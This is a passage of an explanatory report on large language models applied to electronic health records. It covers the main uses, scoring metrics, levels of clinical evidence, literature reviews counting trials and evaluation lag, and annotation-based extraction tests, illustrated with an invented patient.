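# Large language models in electronic health records: which uses have evidence and which lack clinical validation

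## Health records, language models and what counts as clinical validation

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's care. It contains laboratory values, prescriptions and codes in fixed fields, along with the notes that doctors, nurses and therapists write. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Hospitals and researchers now use LLMs on health records for tasks ranging from finding drug names in a note to drafting a reply to a patient. Researchers can measure how well a model does a task by testing it on stored text, but they need a different kind of study to find out whether using it helps patients or staff.

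### What a record holds and why its prose is difficult

EHR adoption among US hospitals rose from 6.6% in 2009 to 81.2% in 2019, according to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *A scoping review of using Large Language Models (LLMs)*. They divide EHR contents into structured data in predefined fields (birth date, prescriptions, allergies, blood pressure), unstructured data (clinical notes, discharge summaries, radiology and pathology reports) and semi-structured data (such as test values with their timestamps).

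Alerts and research databases depend on structured fields because computers can search those fields directly. Clinicians, however, find prose more convenient, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) attribute to the extra work of structured entry in *A large language model for electronic health records*. As a result, many facts exist only in the notes. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (2025) cites an audit at a London hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses were on the problem list, the structured list of a patient's conditions.

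Gaps in allergy records can be dangerous. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared the drug-allergy entries of 223 patients in a Madrid hospital's system with those in the region's primary care system. Of these patients, 94 had an entry only in the hospital system and 36 only in the primary care system. Five had the allergy recorded only in free text, where an automatic prescription check would not find it. One patient, whose electronic record had no entry for an amoxicillin allergy, went into anaphylactic shock after receiving the drug.

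An invented patient will serve for the rest of the definitions. Ruth Doyle, aged 67, comes into hospital with a chest infection, and the admitting doctor types:

> 67F, RA, T2DM. Metformin 500 mg BD. Rash with amoxicillin 2019. Cough 4/7, denies chest pain. CXR: RLL consolidation, no effusion. Sats 94% on RA. Start doxycycline.

Written out in full, the note describes a woman who has rheumatoid arthritis and type 2 diabetes, takes metformin twice a day and once had a rash after amoxicillin. She has coughed for four days without chest pain. The X-ray shows consolidation (airspace filled with fluid or pus) in the lower lobe of the right lung and no fluid around the lung, and her oxygen saturation is 94% on room air. In the structured part of her record, the prescription table lists metformin at 1,000 mg twice a day since March, and the allergy field is "none known".

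"RA" occurs twice in that note with two different meanings. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Martin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same abbreviation as an example, giving "right atrium" as a third meaning, and notes that many short forms are used at only one institution and that clinicians rarely spell them out at first use. Abbreviations are difficult for human readers too. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (2022) cites a count of 750 abbreviations in 100 discharge summaries, and an experiment in which patients' comprehension of ten common abbreviations rose from 62% to 95% when they saw the full words.

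Copying produces errors like the outdated metformin dose. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of the text was duplicated, with the share rising from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Their method misses paraphrases, so it probably undercounts duplication. The study also covers only one health system, which has many trainees and may not be typical. Steinkamp and colleagues consider copying rational because clinicians have to carry a fact into the newest note to keep it visible. But copying also spreads errors, so a model given the whole record may receive a wrong dose more often than the right one.

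Negation can also cause errors, because clinicians write down what a patient does not have. A keyword search for "effusion" would flag Ruth Doyle, who has none. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give harder examples from radiology reports in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*. In "tibial shaft fractures without displacement", the fracture is present and only the displacement is absent. An infarct that "cannot be excluded" remains a possible finding despite the negative wording. They note that false positives can make up as much as 40% of the terms an alert system highlights, enough for clinicians to stop trusting it.

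Finally, entries in a record can conflict. *EHRCon* (2024) gives the example of a heart rate of 167 that is dated 2 February in a note and 6 February in the table. *Data Quality–Driven Improvement in Health Care* (2024) describes diabetic patients with codes for both type 1 and type 2 disease in the same source. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), Kwon, Kim and colleagues had annotators check 8,042 items in 105 notes against the structured tables. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified collection of records from one Boston hospital. The annotators labelled 27% of the items (2,195) inconsistent, and the share was 42% in discharge summaries. These figures overstate how often notes and tables contradict each other, because an item also counted as inconsistent if the tables lacked the information.

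### Encoder models and generative models

Almost all current language models use the transformer, a network design in which the representation of each word depends on the words around it. The models differ in what they are trained to do with these representations.

An encoder model, such as Google's BERT, learns by predicting words hidden in a text. It outputs a set of numbers for each word. To apply it to a task, developers add a small classifier and train both on labelled examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained GatorTron, an encoder with up to 8.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on more than 90 billion words, including over 82 billion from clinical notes at the University of Florida. They then fine-tuned it separately for five tasks.

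A generative model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT series, learns to predict the next word, which lets it generate text. The user gives it an instruction, called a prompt, with no worked examples ("zero-shot") or a few ("few-shot"). Depending on the prompt, the same model can list drugs, shorten a letter or answer a question.

On Ruth Doyle's note, an encoder fine-tuned for drug names labels the word "metformin" as "drug". A generative model writes out a list, which may not keep the note's wording. Weng and colleagues needed a separate alignment program to map such output back onto the original reports before they could score it. Generated text can also contain hallucinations, which are statements that the record does not support and which a labelling model cannot make. Omissions are clinically relevant facts that the text leaves out. As McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer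 on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, the same input may give different answers on different runs, and the phrasing of the prompt matters, so a sound test repeats its runs and fixes the settings.

Whether encoders or generative models do better depends on the task and on how many labelled examples are available. Sarker, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Digital Health*, concluded that encoders still outperformed generative models at classification and entity recognition when training labels were available. The gap is now small, at least for negation. With 4,200 labelled reports, the encoders of Weng and colleagues reached F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985 (F1 is explained below; its maximum is 1). GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 with ten examples, at about two cents a report. A hospital that already has the labels loses no performance by using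 an encoder, but most hospitals do not have them.

Researchers use the term "LLM" differently. Li and colleagues count BERT as one, and the title of the GatorTron paper applies the term to an encoder, whereas Sarker and colleagues use it mainly for generative models. Two reviews of "LLMs in health records" may therefore cover rather different sets of studies.

### Seven uses, with one patient

The studies fall under seven uses.

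- Entity recognition finds the words that name something of interest and labels their type. In the admission note, "metformin", "amoxicillin" and "doxycycline" are drugs, and "consolidation" is a finding.
- Information extraction adds the attributes and relations and puts the result into fixed fields: metformin, 500 mg, twice daily, current; amoxicillin, rash, 2019; effusion, absent.
- Summarisation condenses. Eight years of Ruth Doyle's notes become half a page for the doctor who admits her. The work of an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the note from it, belongs here too, although its source is speech.
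- Decision support offers advice on what to do for this patient, e.g. a warning that the ward's usual antibiotic for pneumonia contains amoxicillin.
- Coding picks entries from an official list for billing and statistics. In the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), her stay might receive J18.1 for lobar pneumonia and E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications.
- Patient communication produces text for the patient to read, such as a draft answer when she writes to ask whether she can stop the antibiotic now that the cough has gone.
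- Research data extraction fills in a study's dataset. For a project on pneumonia in people with rheumatoid arthritis, the model turns her record into one row (arthritis: yes; antibiotic: doxycycline; effusion: no) and does the same for thousands of others. Screening records for patients who might join a trial is a close relative.

These tasks overlap. Entity recognition is normally the first step of extraction, and research data extraction is the same operation done for researchers, with the patient rather than the sentence as the unit. Coding resembles both, but billing rules decide which conditions count for a stay, so a disease can be clearly documented in the notes and correctly missing from the codes. This difference mattered in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether models could tell which of 29 conditions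 a note documents. For the study, people read the notes afresh instead of relying on the stored codes, which vary between institutions and often leave out secondary diagnoses.

Summaries and patient messages overlap with decision support. If a summary omits the amoxicillin rash, the next prescription may be wrong, just as it might be after bad advice. A reply about stopping an antibiotic is advice, whatever the software's label. Li and colleagues use a different set of seven headings, which describe language tasks such as text classification and dialogue systems. The uses above are grouped by the job done in a hospital or research office, because the benefit or harm depends on that job.

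### Precision, recall and F1

Tests of the labelling uses compare a model's output with a reference standard, the answer the researchers treat as correct. Suppose Ruth Doyle's full record contains 100 true mentions of drugs, and a model returns 90 items, of which 81 are right.

Precision is the share of the returned items that are right: 81/90 = 0.90. Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of the true items that the model found: 81/100 = 0.81. The model has made nine false entries and missed 19 drugs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two figures:

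F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.81 / 1.71 ≈ 0.85

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is usually closer to the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is less useful when the condition being sought is rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition documented in 5% of notes, for which a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every patient with the condition. The opposite failure occurred when Mukherjee and colleagues tested 46 models on 380 notes. One very small model had 100% recall and 15.1% precision, the same scores as a model that always answers "yes", since 15.1% of the 11,020 pairs of note and condition in the reference standard were positive.

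A single F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes more often, because it weights missed conditions and false positives equally by convention, regardless of their clinical importance. In the same study, GPT-4 scored 70.3% and Llama 3.1 70B, a model with openly available weights, scored 71.2%. GPT-4 missed 39% of the conditions present, and 17% of its positive answers were wrong. Llama missed 22%, and about a third of its positive answers were wrong. Misses matter more for an allergy check, while false positives may matter more for an alert that often interrupts doctors. Most of the 46 models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures illustrate the measure better than they describe current systems.

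Reported scores also depend on the scoring rule. GatorTron marked "a mildly dilated ascending aorta" as a problem, while an older encoder marked only "mildly dilated". Strict matching counts the shorter answer as an error, but lenient matching accepts it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, therefore want studies to state which rule they used. The type of average also affects the score. A micro-average gives every case equal weight, so common conditions dominate it, while a macro-average gives HIV infection (12 of the 380 notes) as much weight as hypertension (192).

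All of these scores depend on the quality of the reference standard. In Mukherjee's study, a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston notes and a medical student labelled the others, both under a senior radiologist. Kwon and colleagues had two annotators work through each note independently and then resolve their differences. When readers disagree about what a note means, some of the errors counted against a model are actually errors in the reference labels.

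Free text for human readers is hard to score against a single correct answer because one record can have many good summaries. Some automatic measures count the short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text, and McKinney and colleagues warn that these may penalise a correct answer for being phrased differently. Measures that compare numerical vectors of the two texts give more credit for paraphrase, but they can miss differences in numbers and negations, such as "effusion" versus "no effusion". Studies of summaries and messages therefore rely on clinicians' ratings and on counts of hallucinations and omissions.

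### Kinds of evaluation and five levels of evidence

A retrospective study uses stored records. It is quick and inexpensive and can include thousands of cases, but it can suffer from what McKinney and colleagues call temporal leakage. For example, if a model meant to recognise sepsis receives a record showing that doctors have already started antibiotics, the record partly reveals the diagnosis. In a prospective study, researchers decide what to measure first and then follow cases as they occur. Some hospitals begin with a silent run, in which the model processes live records but no clinician sees the output.

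Internal validation uses held-out data from the same source as the data used to develop the tool, while external validation uses data from a different institution, population or period. Data from several branches of one hospital still count as internal, so Weng and colleagues, who drew on three branches, rightly call their work internal validation. Their split also allowed reports from the same patient to appear in both the training and test sets, a form of overlap that Chen, He and colleagues ask studies to guard against. The distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody trained it at the hospital. Developers instead fit the prompt to local notes, so a fair external test uses notes from a place that had no part in writing the prompt. If the test notes come from a public collection such as MIMIC, the model's training data may also have included them.

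A randomised study assigns the tool by chance, usually to individual clinicians or whole institutions, and compares them with others working without it. Only this design gives good grounds for attributing a difference to the tool rather than, for example, to the enthusiasm of doctors who volunteered to use it. Researchers must still choose which outcome to measure. Changes in the time spent on a note are easy to link to the software. Deaths matter more, but so many other things affect them that a trial of ordinary size may not detect an effect.

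In this report, clinical validation means evidence that a tool is safe and improves something that matters when its intended users apply it to real patients in its intended setting. The sections below sort the evidence into five levels, based on how close each study comes to that standard.

| Level | Type of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated cases or exam questions | Knowledge and skill under tidy conditions | Performance on real notes |
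| 2 | Real records from one site | Agreement with a reference standard at that site | Performance elsewhere |
| 3 | Records from other sites | Whether accuracy carries over | What clinicians do with the output |
| 4 | Prospective use in care | Errors, uptake and time in live work | Whether the tool caused any change |
| 5 | Randomised comparison in care | The difference the tool makes to a measured outcome | Other outcomes, other settings |

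These levels are only for sorting the evidence in this report and are not an established scale, but they are similar to two published schemes. McKinney and colleagues describe tiers of evidence that run from retrospective benchmarks through silent prospective use to randomised comparison with routine care. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) separates exam-style tasks, simulated scenarios and studies with real patient data, and includes randomised trials in the last group. A silent run belongs at the bottom of level 4 because it uses new cases but doesn't change anyone's care.

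A study's level does not measure its quality. A careful external test on 5,000 records can be more informative than a randomised trial of 20 doctors with a poorly chosen outcome. Some uses also don't need evidence at the highest level. When a model fills in a research dataset, its output isn't used to treat anyone, so a sound comparison with manual chart review at several sites may be most of what a researcher needs. For advice on Ruth Doyle's antibiotic, studies at levels 1 to 3 cannot provide clinical validation, however high the scores, because no doctor in them acted on the output.

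### What a scoping review can and cannot show

Much of what people say about this field rests on reviews, many of them scoping reviews. A systematic review uses a fixed method of search and selection to answer a defined question, such as whether drafted notes save time. It usually appraises the quality of each study and may pool the results. A scoping review maps what research exists. *Systematic review or scoping review?* (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018) lists its proper purposes, which include finding gaps in knowledge, clarifying concepts and examining how researchers conduct their studies. A scoping review generally does not assess the risk of bias in the studies it includes, as Part 7 of the series *Practical guidance to qualitative research* (2023) explains, so weak studies count as much as strong ones. Kugic and colleagues, for example, went through more than 6,500 records on clinical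 abbreviations and kept 19 studies. They could report which methods researchers had tried, and that most of the studies had restricted the kinds of abbreviation they covered, but not which method a hospital should buy. Even if every included study reported success, the review would not show what happens to patients. *The Rise of Scoping Reviews in Nursing Science*, a 2025 editorial in the journal *Nursing Reports*, makes it a condition of publication that scoping reviews do not imply that something is effective unless a systematic review or meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) has followed. Scoping reviews provide better evidence of gaps in the research. If a broad search finds hardly any prospective studies of a use, that shows how little prospective research exists, regardless of how good the individual studies were.

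## What the reviews counted

Several teams have tried to count the studies in this field. They agree that few studies examine a tool in use in patient care, but their totals range from four studies to 11,628 records, and they disagree about which uses researchers have studied most. Narrower reviews each cover one use, such as summarisation, extraction from cancer records or digital scribes. Percentages from the broad reviews are hard to interpret without knowing which studies each team included.

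### Reviews of work on health records

Li and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work that includes preprints, for papers from January 2018 to March 2024 whose title or abstract named both a language model and an electronic record. They found 650 and kept 329. Two authors read each paper together and assigned it to one or more of seven language tasks. Entity recognition, information extraction, and diagnosis and prediction had the most papers, while only a few dealt with summarisation. Most of the work used encoders, nearly always BERT or a model derived from it. Generative models overtook encoders only in the first quarter of 2024, the last quarter searched, so the review is now mainly a record of the field before that change. Of the 329 papers, 46 used MIMIC-III, a dataset from a single hospital.

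Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, searched PubMed and Web of Science for peer-reviewed articles from 1 January 2023 to 9 November 2024. They accepted only studies that ran a generative model on original EHR data and reported quantitative results. They excluded studies that used only encoders, preprints, exam questions, synthetic records and work in languages other than English. Of 18,735 articles, 196 qualified. Decision support accounted for 122 of them (62.2%), summarisation for 11 (5.6%) and patient communication for 10 (5.1%). Radiology was the most common specialty, with 51 studies, 28 of which used a model to write or rewrite documents such as reports.

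All 196 studies used real records, but Du and colleagues did not require a prospective design. The uses they list include diagnosing glaucoma from case descriptions, grading the severity of ulcerative colitis in emergency patients, and predicting disability three months after a clot is removed from the brain. Researchers can test all of these on stored cases without any doctor seeing the model's answer. The studies are also hard to compare because they used 35 automatic text measures and 22 other kinds of measure. Only three studies checked whether the automatic scores agreed with human ratings, and none of the scores correlated closely with those ratings.

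In a companion review, *Performance and improvement strategies for adapting generative large language models*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-sorted the 196 studies from the same search and got different numbers. Decision support now had 112 studies instead of 122, and the figures for summarisation and patient communication had swapped, to 10 and 11. The ranking changes little, but the differences show how much a share quoted to one decimal place depends on judgement. Only 24 of the 196 studies had measured the effect of techniques for improving a model's performance, such as fine-tuning or putting worked examples in the prompt. In three of them such techniques did not necessarily help, and in two others a small fine-tuned model did better than a large one.

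### Reviews of medicine as a whole

Chen and colleagues included any peer-reviewed study of an LLM in clinical medicine, whether or not it used a health record. They used an LLM to help sort the papers and identified 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 tested the models on exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used real patient data. Of the studies with real patient data, 19 (fewer than 2%) were prospective randomised trials.

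The same review collected 1,046 head-to-head comparisons between models and people. The models did better in 33% of them, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. At least a quarter of the studies, more than 1,150, had samples smaller than 30. Even with 30 cases, a model that gets 27 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

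Bedi, Liu and colleagues reported an even lower share of real data in *JAMA* in 2025. Only 5% of the 519 studies they reviewed used data from real patient care, and most of the others tested answers to medical exams, according to Inside Precision Medicine. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that 95.4% of the studies assessed accuracy, 15.8% assessed fairness and 4.6% assessed readiness for deployment. Only 1.2%, or about six studies, assessed calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Billing codes and prescriptions each made up 0.2% of the applications, or about one study each.

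Two further reviews looked more directly for use in care. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, searched seven databases for January 2019 to April 2026, screened 5,520 records and kept 78 studies. Of these, 27 covered decision support, 21 documentation and summarisation, and 20 patient communication. The models worked only on benchmarks or stored data in 52 studies, in a simulated workflow in 17, and as part of real care in nine. Ferreira and Rosa also list ten prospective observational studies and six controlled trials. Because only nine studies involved real care, at least seven of these 16 did not.

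*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, a 2025 systematic review, included only studies of real-world use. The search covered four databases and work published from January 2015 to April 2025, and four studies qualified.

### An evidence map of 11,628 records

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) made the largest of these counts in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They searched PubMed for January 2023 to June 2026, combining one set of model terms with fourteen sets of clinical terms, and kept 11,628 records after removing duplicates and undated items. They used a program to match fixed text patterns against titles and abstracts, and to take each study's design from its PubMed publication type, rather than reading the papers one by one. The count includes reviews and commentaries.

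The number of records rose from 52 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026. Over the whole period, 296 records (2.5%) had what Bin Tareaf and colleagues call a trial-grade design, meaning randomised, controlled or prospective. These were 84 randomised trials, four other clinical trials and 208 observational studies. Some of the 296 probably don't meet that definition, because PubMed's label for observational studies can also cover work on stored records. But the 2.5% may also be too low, because indexers sometimes add labels late or omit them, and the 11,628 records include reviews and commentaries, which could never have been trials. The figure is therefore rough, but correcting for these last two problems would probably still leave trial-grade designs rare.

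The share of trial-grade studies has hardly changed. It was 1.9% in the first quarter, based on a single study, 3.3% in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.5% a year later. The number of trial-grade studies rose from one a quarter to about 59, but other publications increased about as fast. North America contributed the most records, but only 1.5% of them were trial-grade, or roughly 50 studies. The share was 3.9% in Europe and 3.7% in East Asia, or roughly 100 studies from each.

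### Evaluation lag and the age of the models in trials

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measured how old the tested models were. For each study they took the newest model named and counted the quarters of a year from its release until the study appeared. They call this figure the evaluation lag:

lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest release among the models named

The program recognises model families but not exact versions, so it assumes each study used the latest release in the family available at publication. For example, if the abstract of a trial published in the second quarter of 2026 mentions GPT-4, the program assumes GPT-4.1, released in the second quarter of 2025, and the lag is four quarters. If the abstract mentions only ChatGPT, the program assumes GPT-3.5, whose last listed release was in the first quarter of 2023, and the lag is 13 quarters.

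Bin Tareaf and colleagues could calculate a lag for 5,775 records, about half. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from four months to eighteen. Some of that rise was inevitable, because a family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. To allow for this, they calculated what the lag would have been if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of families. It would have reached 10.92 quarters. The lag actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, against 0.753 in this scenario, so the move to newer models cancelled about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753). The last two points on the curve may be a little too high, because the table of releases stops at the end of 2025 and studies of 2026 models get an older release date.

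Randomised trials tested older models than other study designs did. The median trial evaluated a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjustment for publication date, the median lag was 4.6 quarters longer for trials than for other empirical studies. In a second regression, which compared means, the difference was 1.57 quarters and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

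Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials lag mainly because trial teams picked old models, not because recruitment, follow-up and peer review take time. Of the 58 trials with a measurable lag, 36 (62%) had tested a discontinued family, meaning one with no release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still receiving releases, the lag differed by only 0.02 quarters between trials and other studies. They argue that slow research would have delayed these trials too. They say teams could pick newer models, for instance by naming the newest available model when they register the protocol, or by designing the trial so that the model can be replaced.

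The way the lag is defined weakens that argument. Suppose a team ran a trial with GPT-4 Turbo, released at the end of 2023, and published in the third quarter of 2025. The program treats it as a trial of GPT-4.1 and records a lag of one quarter, when the true figure is seven. For a family that keeps getting releases, the measure leaves out most of the time a trial takes. GPT-3.5 stopped getting releases, so the lag for a slow GPT-3.5 trial includes its whole duration, and the trial counts as one of a discontinued family even if the model was current when the team planned it. The comparison also rests on only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it can't rule out an effect of trial length. In their favour, GPT-4 came out in the same quarter as the last GPT-3.5 release in their table, so a team planning a trial after that usually had a newer family to choose from. Choice of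 model clearly plays some part, but it is still unclear how much.

Poor reporting may also account for some of the gap. OpenAI has run several newer models under the name ChatGPT, but the program classifies a bare "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. Judging by the patterns printed in the supplement, it would do the same with "ChatGPT-4o" unless the abstract also mentions GPT-4 separately. The program put 2,070 records in the GPT-3.5 family, with a median lag of eight quarters. This error is especially likely for randomised trials, because only half of the 58 gave a version, an access date or a similar detail, against 83% of studies that compared models. Reporting has improved overall, from 38% of records naming a model in 2023 to 74% in 2026. These figures cover only titles and abstracts, so some of the trials may give the version in the full text.

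A reader who finds a trial of "ChatGPT" needs to check which model the participants used before applying the result to a current product. A trial of GPT-3.5 probably understates the accuracy of newer models, and it can't show whether clinicians would use them safely.

### Why the counts disagree

| Review | Period searched | What the team included | Total | Trials or use in care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
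| Li and colleagues | January 2018 to March 2024 | Encoders and generative models on EHR data, with preprints | 329 | – |
| Du and colleagues | January 2023 to November 2024 | Generative models on original EHR data in English | 196 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | January 2022 to September 2025 | Any clinical task, including exams | 4,609 | 19 randomised trials with real patient data |
| Ferreira and Rosa | January 2019 to April 2026 | Empirical studies, systematic analyses and structured frameworks | 78 | 9 in real care; 6 controlled trials |
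| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | January 2023 to June 2026 | All matching PubMed records, including reviews | 11,628 | 84 randomised trials |

Much of the difference between the two reviews of health records comes from how they treated encoder models. Researchers mostly used BERT and its relatives to label text, so a review that includes them will contain many studies of entity recognition and extraction. Du and colleagues excluded studies that used only encoders and started their search after the release of ChatGPT, and they found many studies of decision support. Neither result is wrong, but someone who read only Du and colleagues' review could easily conclude that hardly anyone had studied extraction.

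Whether a review requires studies to use real records affects the totals even more. Du and colleagues would have excluded more than three quarters of the studies that Chen and colleagues found, because those studies used exam questions or invented cases. The share of decision support also changes. It makes up 28.1% of tasks in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024), a review of studies in which people rated a model's output. Medical education and exams make up another 24.8% of the tasks in that review. Du and colleagues, who excluded exams, put decision support at 62.2%. Without the education and exam tasks, the 28.1% share would rise to about 37%.

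The counts of 19 and 84 randomised trials differ for at least two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues ended their search in September 2025, and roughly half of the records in the review by Bin Tareaf and colleagues appeared after that, at the growth rate they report. If trials grew at the same rate as the other records, this would account for about 40 of the 84. Second, the 19 are trials with real patient data, whereas the 84 are all the records that PubMed labels as randomised trials on any of fourteen subjects, including medical education. An experiment that randomly assigns doctors to solve written cases with or without a chatbot would therefore count only towards the 84. For a hospital that wants to know what happens in care, 19 is the closer figure, though it is now more than a year old.

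"Decision support" is the heading whose meaning varies most. Du and colleagues use it to mean suggestions for diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's history. Bin Tareaf and colleagues combine it with administrative work, and their search terms include ICD coding, billing codes and prior authorisation (the approval an insurer gives before treatment). Their map would count both a program that assigns J18.1 to Ruth Doyle's pneumonia and one that warns her doctor not to prescribe amoxicillin as decision support, although the two need quite different evidence.

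### Numbers of studies and strength of evidence

To show where publishing has outpaced testing, Bin Tareaf and colleagues divided each subject's share of all records by its share of the trial-grade records. A ratio above one means the subject makes up a larger share of all records than of trial-grade ones. They give the counts for four of the fourteen subjects.

| Subject | Records | Trial-grade studies | Trial-grade share | Ratio |
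|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research support | 1,390 | 7 | 0.5% | 4.92 |
| Agentic and multi-agent systems | 678 | 7 | 1.0% | 2.40 |
| Medical question answering | 835 | 9 | 1.1% | 2.30 |
| Medical dialogue summarisation | 54 | 5 | 9.3% | 0.27 |

Research support has the largest ratio of records to trial-grade studies, but this is probably the least worrying gap. The category covers jobs such as screening abstracts for a literature review, where a prospective study with patients would often be irrelevant. Its search terms also include "systematic review", so any systematic review *about* language models could be counted there and add to the records without adding a trial. Agentic systems, which carry out several steps and use other software with little supervision, are a more serious concern. They are the fastest-growing subject in the map, but only seven of their 678 records are trial-grade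 studies. Among papers on safety guardrails, a theme that cuts across all the subjects, just 0.7% are trial-grade.

Dialogue summarisation has the fewest records of the fourteen subjects and the highest share of trial-grade studies. That share, published as 9.26%, is five studies out of 54, so reclassifying two studies would lower it to about 6% or raise it to about 13%. The search terms were phrases such as "ambient scribe", "digital scribe" and "visit note", so the five studies mostly concern software that drafts a note from a consultation. They offer little support for a tool that condenses eight years of Ruth Doyle's notes into half a page, although both tasks are called summarisation. Scribes have probably been trialled more because a hospital can randomly assign them to clinicians and measure the time spent on notes. Treatment advice is harder to test this way, and the 122 decision-support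 studies that Du and colleagues counted do not make up for that difficulty.

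## Tests against annotated notes: entity recognition and information extraction

Entity recognition and information extraction are the easiest uses to test because the right answer is already in the note. Researchers have people annotate stored notes, run a model on the same notes and count how often its output matches the annotations. These tests don't require patients or working clinicians to take part.

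### How a test works

A test begins with a written guideline on what to mark. Annotators, often clinicians or medical students, highlight each drug, test or problem in a set of notes and label its type. Two or more of them mark some of the same notes so that researchers can measure their agreement. After the annotators settle their differences, their marks become the reference standard. The model then labels the notes. If the developers are fine-tuning it, they train it on some of the notes and have it label the rest. A program compares the model's labels with the reference standard and calculates precision, recall and F1.

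In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), five annotators marked problems, tests, drugs and other treatments in 1,588 notes from four sources. One was an experienced medical student, and during training the other four reached F1 scores of 75.4% to 82.5% against that student's marks. In the main phase, each annotator worked in batches of about 25 notes and the student reviewed one to three notes per batch, so most notes probably reflect one person's reading.

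The best model later scored 0.932 on notes from the largest source, which is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. This doesn't mean the model was more accurate than the annotators, because it had trained on more than a thousand notes marked by the same team and had learned the team's habits, and the annotators had probably improved since their training. Hu and colleagues also checked 40 sentences from each source by hand and found an error rate of 7.5% in the reference annotations, from entities that the models had identified but the annotators had missed. The scoring program counts these correct identifications as false positives.

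Some studies don't measure agreement between annotators. Mukherjee and colleagues had no notes labelled by both of their readers, so they could not estimate how much of the models' measured error came from readers disagreeing about the notes. In *Leveraging large language models to mimic domain expert labeling*, four paediatricians each labelled a separate share of 5,350 Turkish emergency records. Its main result is that a fine-tuned GPT-3 model recognised respiratory infections with 99.88% accuracy. That figure matches finding 908 of the 909 true cases, so it is recall and doesn't count false positives.

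### One sentence under two matching rules

Suppose a later note about Ruth Doyle reads: "Severe headache since Monday, no chest pain, mother had breast cancer at 52." The annotators mark "headache", "chest pain" and "breast cancer" as problems. Both strict and relaxed (or lenient) matching require the right type. Strict matching also requires the same first and last words as the annotation, while relaxed matching accepts any overlap. Here is how two possible outputs would score.

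| Model's output | Strict precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 | Relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "severe headache", "chest pain", "breast cancer" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "chest pain", "breast cancer" | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a model extracts "severe headache" where the annotation is "headache", strict matching counts two errors, a false entry and a missed one. A model that misses the headache therefore gets a higher strict score than one that finds it and adds a word. Relaxed matching avoids this but can be too generous, since "cancer" alone would count as correct for "breast cancer". The choice matters in practice because boundary errors were the most common kind of error in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which gives "severe headache" for "headache" as an example.

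A model that marked every span correctly would still give Ruth Doyle the wrong problem list, because she has no chest pain and the breast cancer was her mother's. An extraction system also has to link "no" to the chest pain, "since Monday" to the headache, and "mother" and "at 52" to the cancer. Hu and colleagues call these words modifiers and score the links separately, as relation extraction. Negation is by far the most common modifier of problems in their data. The training notes from their largest source contain 85,457 problems and 46,218 negation links, more than one for every two problems.

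He, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* that temporal relations are expensive to annotate. A model must also find events and dates before it can link them. *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text* reports much lower accuracy when models had to find the treatments and dates themselves than when they received the correct ones and only had to connect them. Relation scores based on hand-marked entities are therefore too optimistic for a system that has to do both steps. The same caution applies to the relation scores of Hu and colleagues, whose models receive each sentence with the main entity already marked.

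### Public notes and contamination

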